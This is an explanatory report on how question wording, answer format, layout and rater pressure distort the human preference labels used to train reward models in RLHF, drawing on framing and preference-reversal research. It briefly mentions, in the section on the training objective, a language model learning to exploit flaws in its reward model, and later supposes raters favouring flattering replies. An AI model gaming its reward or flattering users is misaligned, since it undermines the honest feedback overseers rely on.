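# How the conditions of asking distort the human feedback used to align AI

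## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. Collecting these judgments is much like running a survey. A company asks a person a question, with a certain wording, screen layout and set of working conditions, and records the reply. Psychologists and survey researchers have shown for decades that such details can change people's replies. If they change the replies used to train AI systems, those systems will reflect how the questions were asked as well as the values of the people who answered.

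### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pre-training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator, which a second stage, post-training, turns into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. RLHF comes next and uses people's comparisons of answers.

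*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, uses a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater, the person who judges the outputs, preferred GPT-4's response. The choice alone does not show why. The reason may have been the correct name, the caution, or only the greater length.

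Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes several ways raters record their choices. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, the rater talked with the model and then compared two replies on an eight-point scale, which didn't allow a tie. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle. Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, also allows ties, and some applications ask only for a thumbs up or down on a single response. Anthropic's eight-point ratings were converted to a binary signal before training, so a faint preference counted the same as a strong one. The resulting preference label records only that one response was judged better than another, and both may be wrong.

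Developers then train a reward model on these labels, a model that gives each response a single score. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and add a component that outputs one number. Write r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

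Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each label this means making the following quantity small:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose that partway through training the Ramaphosa response, which the rater preferred, scores 2.0 and the Zuma response scores 1.0. The reward margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, is 1.0. The model therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the Zuma response, the margin would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current scores produces a correction almost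 three times as large as one that agrees with them.

Only differences between scores matter here. Adding ten points to every response's score would leave every probability unchanged, so Liu and colleagues advise interpreting a reward model only by the comparisons and rankings it produces.

In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective has two parts:

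maximize: average score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The second part discourages the language model from straying far from its earlier behavior, and developers set its strength, τ. Without it, the language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving its answers. The scores in this step come from the reward model, not a person, so any error in them affects many responses that no rater compared.

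Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but scores each response by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

### Where human judgments enter in 2026

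Human labels are no longer the only training signal. Some developers use AI feedback, in which a language model, called an AI judge, replaces the human rater. Others use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how quickly the training recipe has changed. In 2022 and 2023 it was a single sequence of imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. By 2024 open recipes used imitation, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, while closed ones used many stages of RLHF. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main component in 2025, and in 2026 developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one.

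Human judgment is still used mainly where no program can check the answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that reliance on RLHF is growing because many realistic tasks lack reliable verifiers. They have some reason to stress this, since they are introducing their own preference-learning method. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a grader to apply, as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without reliable verifiers. Some researchers now combine the two by using preference data to train the models that write the rubrics.

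Experts can also give feedback as written comments. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses such comments to update a reward model for tasks it calls "fuzzy". In its experiments, though, a strong language model stood in for the expert, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people.

Developers' documents confirm that they still use human preferences. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers, engaged through data platforms, who select preferred responses, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. Human judgments are therefore used to test models as well as train them. Google's July summary of Gemini training data (Google, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the post-training material. Google Cloud's *About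 preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can further tune Gemini on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses.

These documents show that developers train models on human feedback, but not how much it influences the models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) says that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications and constitutions. Lambert writes more cautiously that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Outsiders usually cannot find out what question the raters answered.

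### What surrounds the choice

That missing information matters because the reward model's inputs are the prompt and the response, and nothing else. The elicitation context is everything about the asking other than the items judged. It has three broad parts:

- **Wording and format:** the question and its instructions, the answer scale, whether the rater may declare a tie, and the layout of the task.
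- **Presentation:** which response comes first, how the screen displays the text, and whether an AI system's suggestion appears beside it.
- **Pressure:** time limits, fatigue, pay, and the social setting, including who will check the work.

Some changes in wording change what raters are asked to judge, so different labels are expected. For example, a rater asked to choose the more concise answer about South Africa's president may well pick the one that gives only the name. Different labels are a problem when two versions of a task are supposed to measure the same thing. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because the effects of subtle changes are not well studied. Wu (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Aligning to Illusions*, that the elicitation context shapes the training signal in ways that raters, AI judges and standard accuracy scores all fail to detect.

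### Errors that average out and errors that stay

How much harm the context can do depends on whether the error it causes is random or systematic. Random error differs from one reading to the next. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale ten times will get slightly different readings as their feet shift, and the average of the ten is usually more accurate than a single reading. Systematic error pushes every reading the same way. If the pointer rests at two kilograms when the scale is empty, every reading will be two kilograms too high, and averaging a thousand of them won't remove the error.

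Preference labels can contain both chance variation and bias from the conditions of asking. Suppose 73% of raters would choose response A over response B on a neutral page. With enough labels, the Bradley–Terry fit for that pair settles at a margin of about 1.0 in favor of A. If an AI suggestion favoring B appears beside the pair and A's share falls to 62%, the fitted margin drops to about 0.5. Chance alone moves the observed share by roughly five percentage points with 100 labels and by about half a point with 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore removes most of the chance variation but does not reduce the 11-point shift caused by the suggestion.

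Random slips also do some harm. If raters hit the wrong button on one label in ten, A's share in the example falls from 73% to about 68% and its margin from 1.0 to about 0.8. Collecting more labels will not restore the margin. But A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are slips, whereas a strong enough bias toward B puts B ahead.

The scale example also shows the difference between reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, and validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The scale with the bad pointer is reliable because it gives the same wrong weight every morning. A correctly set scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in RLHF, where one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater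 may repeat their own answers when asked again, so both would pass a test of reliability even though they are measuring different things.

People agree only modestly when they judge the same responses. Wu had 50 participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, and the dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed 63% of the time. Carelessness, near-ties and honest differences in values all lower agreement, so the 56.1% figure is not enough to identify the cause.

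In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) offers the rule of thumb that human data are high in noise and low in bias. The agreement figures are consistent with high noise. If bias is also low, buying more labels is a sensible remedy. But if the elicitation context pushes many raters the same way, more labels will mostly make developers more confident in a biased score.

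### The assumption that the asking does not matter

Standard practice takes for granted that the same scores would emerge however the question was asked. Wu calls this treating judgments as "method-independent", and adds that it is what makes one label per pair look sufficient. In symbols, let c stand for the elicitation context. The assumption is that

P(A preferred to B, in context c) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) for every c

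Liu and colleagues review models that multiply the margin between two responses' underlying scores by a number β, which represents how closely a rater's choices track those scores. The models use β for differences between raters, but haste could plausibly lower it too. The distortion is mild if β is small but still positive, because choices move toward fifty-fifty while the order of the responses stays intact.

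The more serious failure adds a term d(c) that favors one response:

P(A preferred to B, in context c) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + d(c))

With a true margin of 1.0 and a d(c) of −0.5, A's share is 62%, as in the earlier example. A true margin of 0.5 and a d(c) of 0 would give the same share. So if every rater saw the pair in the same context, no amount of data on that pair can separate d(c) from the difference between the responses.

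The basic model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Researchers have relaxed this assumption with reward models for groups or individuals, but an individual's score can still depend on how that person was asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide the assumption into three parts: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation across raters recovers the true signal. They consider the model a reasonable approximation when raters understand the criterion the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The question about South Africa's president is probably one of them. They doubt the model for judgments of political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, where a rater may form a preference while answering and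 it is less clear that a true score existed before anyone asked.

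## What counts as an error when the question shapes the preference

Calling a shift in preference labels a measurement error implies that the labels have a correct value. A reading on a bathroom scale has one, because a person has a weight whether or not anyone measures it. The correct value is harder to identify when a rater compares two replies to someone who asks whether to forgive an unfaithful partner.

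The equation with the context term d(c) makes this difficulty easy to miss. In the earlier example, response A's margin was 1.0 on a plain page, which was treated as neutral, and 0.5 beside an AI suggestion favoring B. The true margin could be 1.0, with the suggestion lowering it by 0.5. It could also be 0.5, with the plain page raising it by 0.5, or 0.75, with an error of 0.25 in each direction. All three fit the data exactly, because adding any constant to the true margin and subtracting it from d(c) in every context leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers can therefore use labels from many contexts to estimate how much the errors differ between contexts, but not to find which context has zero error. Treating the plain page as neutral was a judgment that needs a reason from outside the labels.

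### When neither wording is neutral

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs for fighting an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first program.

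Each person saw only one version, so the experiment could not observe anyone changing their answer. But if the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least about half of the people would have answered differently under the other wording. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the margin for the program with the certain outcome moves from about +0.9 to −1.3, so the preference reverses. The two versions are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 live and the other 400 die. If a student took it to mean at least 200, the two versions posed different questions.

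Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by people's tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when they look like losses. The same outcomes look like gains when described by the number of people saved and like losses when described by the number who die. Neither description is the neutral one. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to traveling through mountains. If the relative height of two peaks seems to change as you move, you know that at least one impression was wrong, even if you can't tell which. A surveyor can measure the peaks, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for preferences.

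Sometimes comparing frames does show which preference is the error. In another problem, 150 people faced two decisions at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better however the gamble turns out. Yet 73% of people picked the worse pair and 3% the better one. When 86 other people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

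The popular pair of gambles is safe to call an error, because anyone who wants more money will agree once they see the totals. No such calculation settles the disease problem, and Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which preference a person should give up. Preference labels include both kinds of case. The question about South Africa's president resembles the gambles because a fact settles most of it, while a choice between a blunt reply and a gentle one is more like the disease problem.

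### Missing opinions and preferences built on the spot

Some people may have no preference that the wording could distort. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was low, and many answers looked close to random. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results a great deal. Knowledgeable people also give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

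Giving different answers to the same question is, by itself, weak evidence that a person has no opinion. They may have changed their mind or read a vague question in two ways. The evidence is stronger when their answers also fail to predict what they do and have no relation to their views on similar subjects, as Ghafouri and colleagues report of non-attitudes.

More labels will average out the error from non-attitudes only if nothing in the context favors one response. A rater with no preference has a true margin of zero, so the chance of choosing A is sigmoid(d(c)), which depends only on the context. If d(c) is 0.5 for every rater, 62% of the labels from raters with no preference will favor A, and the reward model will learn a preference that none of them had.

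In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different possibility, the constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on the considerations the question brings to mind. On this account, people have considerations they care about but no complete ranking of options. Suppose a rater values both candor and kindness, and compares two replies to a user with a weak business plan. Instructions that mention honesty may lead her to choose the blunt reply, while instructions that mention the user's feelings may lead her to choose the gentle one. Both choices are sincere and both reveal something about her values, but neither shows how she would weigh candor against kindness in general. The form of the answer can also matter, since people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher.

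### Choice as a function of options and frame

Economists have faced the same difficulty with consumers, and some of them describe it without deciding in advance which context is the neutral one. In Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, a choice depends on two things:

choice(S, f) = the option a person picks from the set S in frame f

A frame is observable information that affects a choice but should not matter to a rational assessment of the options. Examples include the order of names on a ballot, a default option and a deadline. The term is narrower than "elicitation context" because it excludes instructions that change what the rater should look for.

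Someone has to decide which features belong to the options and which to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if another person made the decision on the chooser's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the option, but the moment at which the chooser decides would not, so it is part of the frame. By this test, a response's length is part of the response, because the user will have to read it whoever selects it, while its position on the rater's screen is part of the frame.

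Bernheim and Rangel then propose a cautious rule. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer:

x ranks above y if choice(S, f) ≠ y for every frame f and every set S that contains both

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and a rater judges three responses at the start of a shift and again at the end. One offers frank criticism, one offers warm encouragement, and one would fit any story.

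| Responses shown | Choice at the start of the shift | Choice at the end of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and warm | Frank | Warm |
| Frank and generic | Frank | Frank |
| Warm and generic | Warm | Warm |
| All three | Frank | Warm |

The rater never picks the generic response when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. The frank and warm responses each win once, so the rule produces a partial ordering that does not rank them against each other.

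A reward model cannot leave the two responses unranked, because it must score the frank one above, below or level with the warm one. Level scores would treat the responses as tied, which is different from being unranked. If they were tied, correcting a spelling mistake in the frank response should make it win at both times of day, but the tired rater would probably still choose the warm one.

The rule's rankings never go in a circle. If every response in a group ranked below another in the group, a rater who saw them all could not pick any of them, but raters do pick one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that draws finer distinctions will sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

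The rule would rank almost nothing if applied literally to preference labels, though, because with enough labels someone will pick each response by accident. A practical version could rank two responses only if the fitted margin between them keeps the same sign in every frame. The sign stays the same in the example with the AI suggestion, so only the size of A's lead is in doubt. In the disease problem the sign changes, so the rule would not rank the two options.

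The result also depends on which frames are included. Adding a frame can remove rankings but never create them. If the rater also worked under a ten-second limit and always chose the generic response because it was the shortest, the last two rankings in the example would disappear. Salant and Rubinstein give an extreme case in which a buyer weighs each product's value by how often it is advertised. Enough advertising can make the buyer choose any product, so we can't infer anything about what the buyer values from the choices across all frames.

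They also show that the rule can fail to separate what a person prefers from how she searches. A rater might prefer accurate responses but read the shorter one first and sometimes stop there. She picks the accurate response whenever she reads both, but the rule still leaves the pair unranked because it counts choices caused by her reading order the same as choices that reflect her preference. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, provided the analyst states the reasons. Excluding judgments made under the ten-second limit seems reasonable. Excluding those made at the end of the shift is harder to justify, since tiredness may have made the rater careless or more sympathetic to a discouraged writer. To decide, the analyst needs some idea of what an undistorted judgment would be.

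### Four candidates for the true value

One candidate is a latent preference, a stable ranking beneath the biases that the labels measure poorly. Behavioral economists often look for it by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. For preference labels, it would mean estimating d(c) and subtracting it.

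Infante and colleagues object that this pictures a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits on attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But this knowledge may not settle the choice unless some formula fixes how much pleasure is worth a given amount of health. He still feels Joe's pull toward whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it. Removing Joe's mistakes may therefore leave the effect of the display in place.

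The critique accepts that a choice can be clearly mistaken when there is an independent standard to judge it by. For example, some households buy energy from a supplier that charges more for exactly the same product, and it is reasonable to say that they would prefer to pay less. An experiment with coffee mugs is a harder case. The median value was $7.12 among students who had just received a mug and were asked to sell it, and $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but it does not show which figure is wrong.

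In his reply, Hausman (2016) questions the claims that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. He denies that purification needs an inner agent. If a woman goes on sugar binges, he argues, her concern for her health and her immediate regret are enough evidence that she would rather not binge. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a related answer, in which purified preferences are those a person would hold if their attitudes fitted together coherently, whatever mental process produced them. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

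The coherence account avoids the strange inner agent, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Someone who reversed their choice in the disease problem could become coherent by taking the certain program under both wordings or by gambling under both. Regret or a settled commitment may decide between them, as it does for the woman with the sugar binges, but a rater comparing two tones of voice may have neither. Sugden has since proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, and Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, argues that this alternative also has limits. Sugden's proposal would be hard to apply to a reward model anyway, because the model has to score responses before any user gets to choose.

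Another candidate for the true value is a reflective judgment, which is what raters would conclude after seeing the rival wordings and thinking them over. This can work, as it did with the gambles, where the error was obvious once the totals were in view. Tversky and Kahneman also suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" A developer might ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. But reflection has a context too, because somebody decides how long it lasts and which arguments the rater hears first. The rater may also still be torn afterward. Reflection is expensive as well, so developers could more easily use it to check a sample of labels than to collect all of them.

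The part of a preference that stays stable across frames is a more modest target. Developers can look for it by varying the frame and comparing the labels, without a theory of what underlies the choices. Besides leaving gaps, this approach rules out only the influences that developers varied. If raters favor longer responses in every layout and at every time of day, it will count that as a real preference, even if raters were only using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

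Finally, a rater may have no preference until someone asks. Some ways of asking would still be better than others. A label that depends on which button was on the left is a poor basis for training an AI system, even if the rater had no earlier preference. The problem is then the reasons behind the label rather than its accuracy, and developers have to defend their method of asking as fair and suited to its purpose.

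These candidates will usually agree when one response is plainly better, so the choice between them matters little in those cases. When they disagree, the latent preference is the hardest to defend, because the evidence for it is largely the conflicting choices it is supposed to explain. The stable part is the most practical target, as long as developers accept that it will leave some pairs unranked.

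### Sorting the responses

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that one dataset can contain labels with very different relations to a true value. They distinguish four types:

- **Non-attitudes** carry no information about values. In one dataset a rater scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Developers should exclude such responses or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences** carry partial information, which depends on what was salient at the time. Developers should improve the way they ask and interpret the answers with caution.
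- **Measurement artifacts** come from a failure in the task, such as a confusing instruction or a rater who did not read the response. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect the rater's real values or tastes, though some are more settled than others. They tend to last over time, survive rewording, predict behavior and fit the person's related attitudes. These are the ones to train on, with methods that can represent disagreement between people.

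The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. It distinguishes a non-attitude from a constructed preference mainly by whether the material gives anyone a reasonable basis for a preference. This is a judgment about the material, not an observation of what the rater thinks. A rater might have real views about greetings, or none about a serious political question. The categories are more useful for deciding what to do with a group of labels than for diagnosing a single one.

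Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types need different treatment, in response to the objection that the field already has the right tools. They agree that a statistician could extend the Bradley–Terry model with terms for each rater and each item to absorb any inconsistency. But suppose a rater picks A in 75% of contexts. Training on a weak preference for A may be reasonable if the variation reflects a shifting balance of legitimate considerations, but not if it comes from surface wording or presentation order.

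The 75% figure also depends on which contexts the developer included. Suppose raters choose A 90% of the time on one layout and 40% on another. If they see both layouts equally often, they choose A 65% of the time overall, but if they see the first nine times as often as the second, they choose it 85% of the time. A richer model can estimate the gap accurately, but people still have to decide which layout, or which mix, should set the score.

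### What the rater is there to do

That decision is easier once the developer has said why the raters' judgments count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, with a representative group acting as a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer. Coyne's sample questions, adapted here, show how the standard of error changes with the role.

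| Rater's role | A question that suits it | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Which response best fits company policy? | The designers would have chosen differently |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this response true? | The label conflicts with the facts |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | The labels misstate what the community thinks |
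| Authority | Speaking for your community, how should we balance helpfulness and harm? | The group was unrepresentative, or someone steered it |

Whether the AI suggestion that moved some raters from response A to response B caused an error depends on what the raters are there to do. If they are there to extend the designers' judgment, and the suggestion accurately conveys that the designers prefer B, the shift makes the labels more accurate. The labels also become more accurate if the question is factual and the suggestion identifies a real mistake in A. If the developer wants to know what the community already thinks, the same suggestion biases the answer. If the raters have the authority to decide, steering them is wrong even when B is the better response. An influence irrelevant to the task, such as a response's position on the screen, is an error whatever the raters' role.

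The usual quality checks also depend on the raters' role. Testing raters against the designers' answers makes sense only if the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. High agreement between raters is a good sign when they are judging a fact or applying a company policy, but when they represent a divided public, disagreement is part of the result, and a developer who removes the dissenters introduces an error.

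Published projects differ on what counts as an error, often without saying so. Coyne notes that OpenAI described the aim of its 2022 work on InstructGPT as matching its researchers' preferences, and selected raters partly by their agreement with those researchers. Anthropic's researchers that year let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. A label that OpenAI would have counted as a mistake could therefore have been useful evidence for Anthropic.

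Many instructions don't specify the rater's role. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether they should apply company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some of the apparent noise comes from raters interpreting their role differently. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities: designers can reasonably decide an assistant's tone, facts should settle a question about a drug dose, and a representative group should decide how the assistant handles political controversy.

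Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences do not adequately represent human values. They argue that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Even a stable preference could then be mistaken. If every rater preferred a flattering reply however the question was framed, the labels would be consistent, but the reply could still fall short of the agreed standard. Developers would still need people to judge whether responses met the standard, and the wording of the question could influence those judgments too.

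## Question wording, answer format and task layout

Changing one verb in a survey question can change people's answers. In 1941 Rugg asked some people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% answered that the country should not allow the speeches, but only 54% answered that it should forbid them, even though the two answers mean the same thing. Later studies have confirmed the gap.

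Researchers explain the forbid/allow asymmetry in different ways. Rugg thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the asymmetry to indifferent people, who answer no to both questions because they want neither a ban nor permission. Data from four experiments with 1,008 German adults support this explanation. If it accounts for all of Rugg's gap, about 54% of people favored a ban, 25% favored permission and 21% favored neither. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found that the two questions measure the same attitude but that people express it differently on the two answer scales. For example, someone mildly opposed to the speeches might answer no to both questions.

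How the choice between "allow" and "forbid" affects AI feedback depends on why it changes people's answers. Suppose a developer shows raters one response at a time and asks either whether an assistant should be allowed to give it or whether the assistant should be forbidden to give it. If the verb only shifts the threshold for saying yes, the approval rate changes for every response but their ranking stays much the same. A side-by-side comparison would cancel this shift because it applies to both responses. If the verb changes what raters think about, the ranking can change too, and a side-by-side comparison would not remove the effect.

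Some evidence suggests that wording can have this deeper effect. In three experiments in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 people considered either forbidding or allowing something, such as barbecues in public parks, and read arguments on both sides. Those who considered forbidding it moved further from their initial attitudes. The researchers assigned the wording at random, so the wording caused the difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tested rewordings of the preference question used in RLHF.

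### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay over many plays. One pair was:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95)
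- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94)

In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If both answers came from the same preference, students would ask more for the bets they had chosen. But they chose the safe bet 51% of the time and priced it higher only 12% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the safe bet's margin falls from about zero to −2.0.

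Careless answers should produce reversals in both directions. In 42.5% of the answers, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. In another experiment, 14 students received careful individual instruction and played for real money, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. An experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency and pressed these 11 to resolve it. Nine changed some answers, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The students always chose before they priced, so the design can't rule out every effect of order, but order alone seems unlikely to raise the price of long shots.

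Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. The safe bet's $4 prize is already close to a fair price, but a fair price for the long shot is about $12 below its $16 prize, and people usually stop adjusting too soon. In the first experiment, the average price was 7 cents below expected value for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare them feature by feature.

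The evidence for this explanation is partly correlational. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the ratio of the two winning amounts correlated 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all with the number who chose the safe bet. The extra amount a student could lose on the long shot correlated 0.82 with the number who chose the safe bet, but did not affect the two bets' prices differently. These students named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest they would accept, and they reversed less often.

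Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* they suggest that people give more weight to a feature when it is compatible with the form of the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar amounts count for more than the probabilities. More generally, people answering on a numerical scale would give more weight to features that are easy to express on that scale.

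It is less clear what this predicts for a score from 1 to 7, since no feature of a chatbot's response is measured in those units. Raters might score a response by starting at 7 and subtracting for each error, but compare two responses by looking only at where they differ. One of the students who played for money similarly said that the long shot's value changed when it appeared alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

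### Scores and comparisons of AI responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scoring AI responses leads to the same preferences as comparing them, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. One group of 13 crowd workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 compared the same responses in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers converted the scores into preferences by treating a response scored 5, for example, as preferred to one scored 4.

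Scores and comparisons gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both picked a winner. Scores produced ties more often than comparisons did (41% against 31%), perhaps because two slightly different responses can easily get the same number.

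Some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if the format hadn't changed. Different people did the two tasks, and even within the comparison task a worker agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. But Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same pairs in both formats, so the rater stayed the same, and the verdicts from the two formats still disagreed 58% of the time. In a smaller test with GPT-4, they disagreed 50% of the time.

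Bansal and colleagues believe that raters attend to different qualities when scoring responses than when comparing them, but their evidence does not settle which ones. They write in their abstract that people score denser responses higher but favor accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss, however, the workers who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while those who scored it marked it down for its density. They also found that pairs tended to be closer in quality when the two formats gave conflicting verdicts, so many of the conflicts involve pairs where a wrong label does limited harm.

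They next tested whether the feedback format affects a trained system. They had too few human labels for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, a method called best-of-N selection. People judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, using both scores and comparisons.

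| Reward model trained on | Gain over unselected Alpaca responses, judged by comparison | Gain, judged by score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Each reward model beat the other when people judged responses in the format it was trained on. This is probably because a reward model learns the qualities that sway raters in its format, best-of-N selection picks responses with more of those qualities, and judges using the same format favor them again. But the score-trained model led by only 0.7 points when people gave scores, which is very weak evidence because chance can move a win rate by up to about four points with 553 prompts. The stronger evidence is that the comparison-trained model's lead of nearly six points disappeared when people gave scores. Scores produce more ties, and a tie counts as half a win, which would shrink all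 the gains but would not by itself remove the lead.

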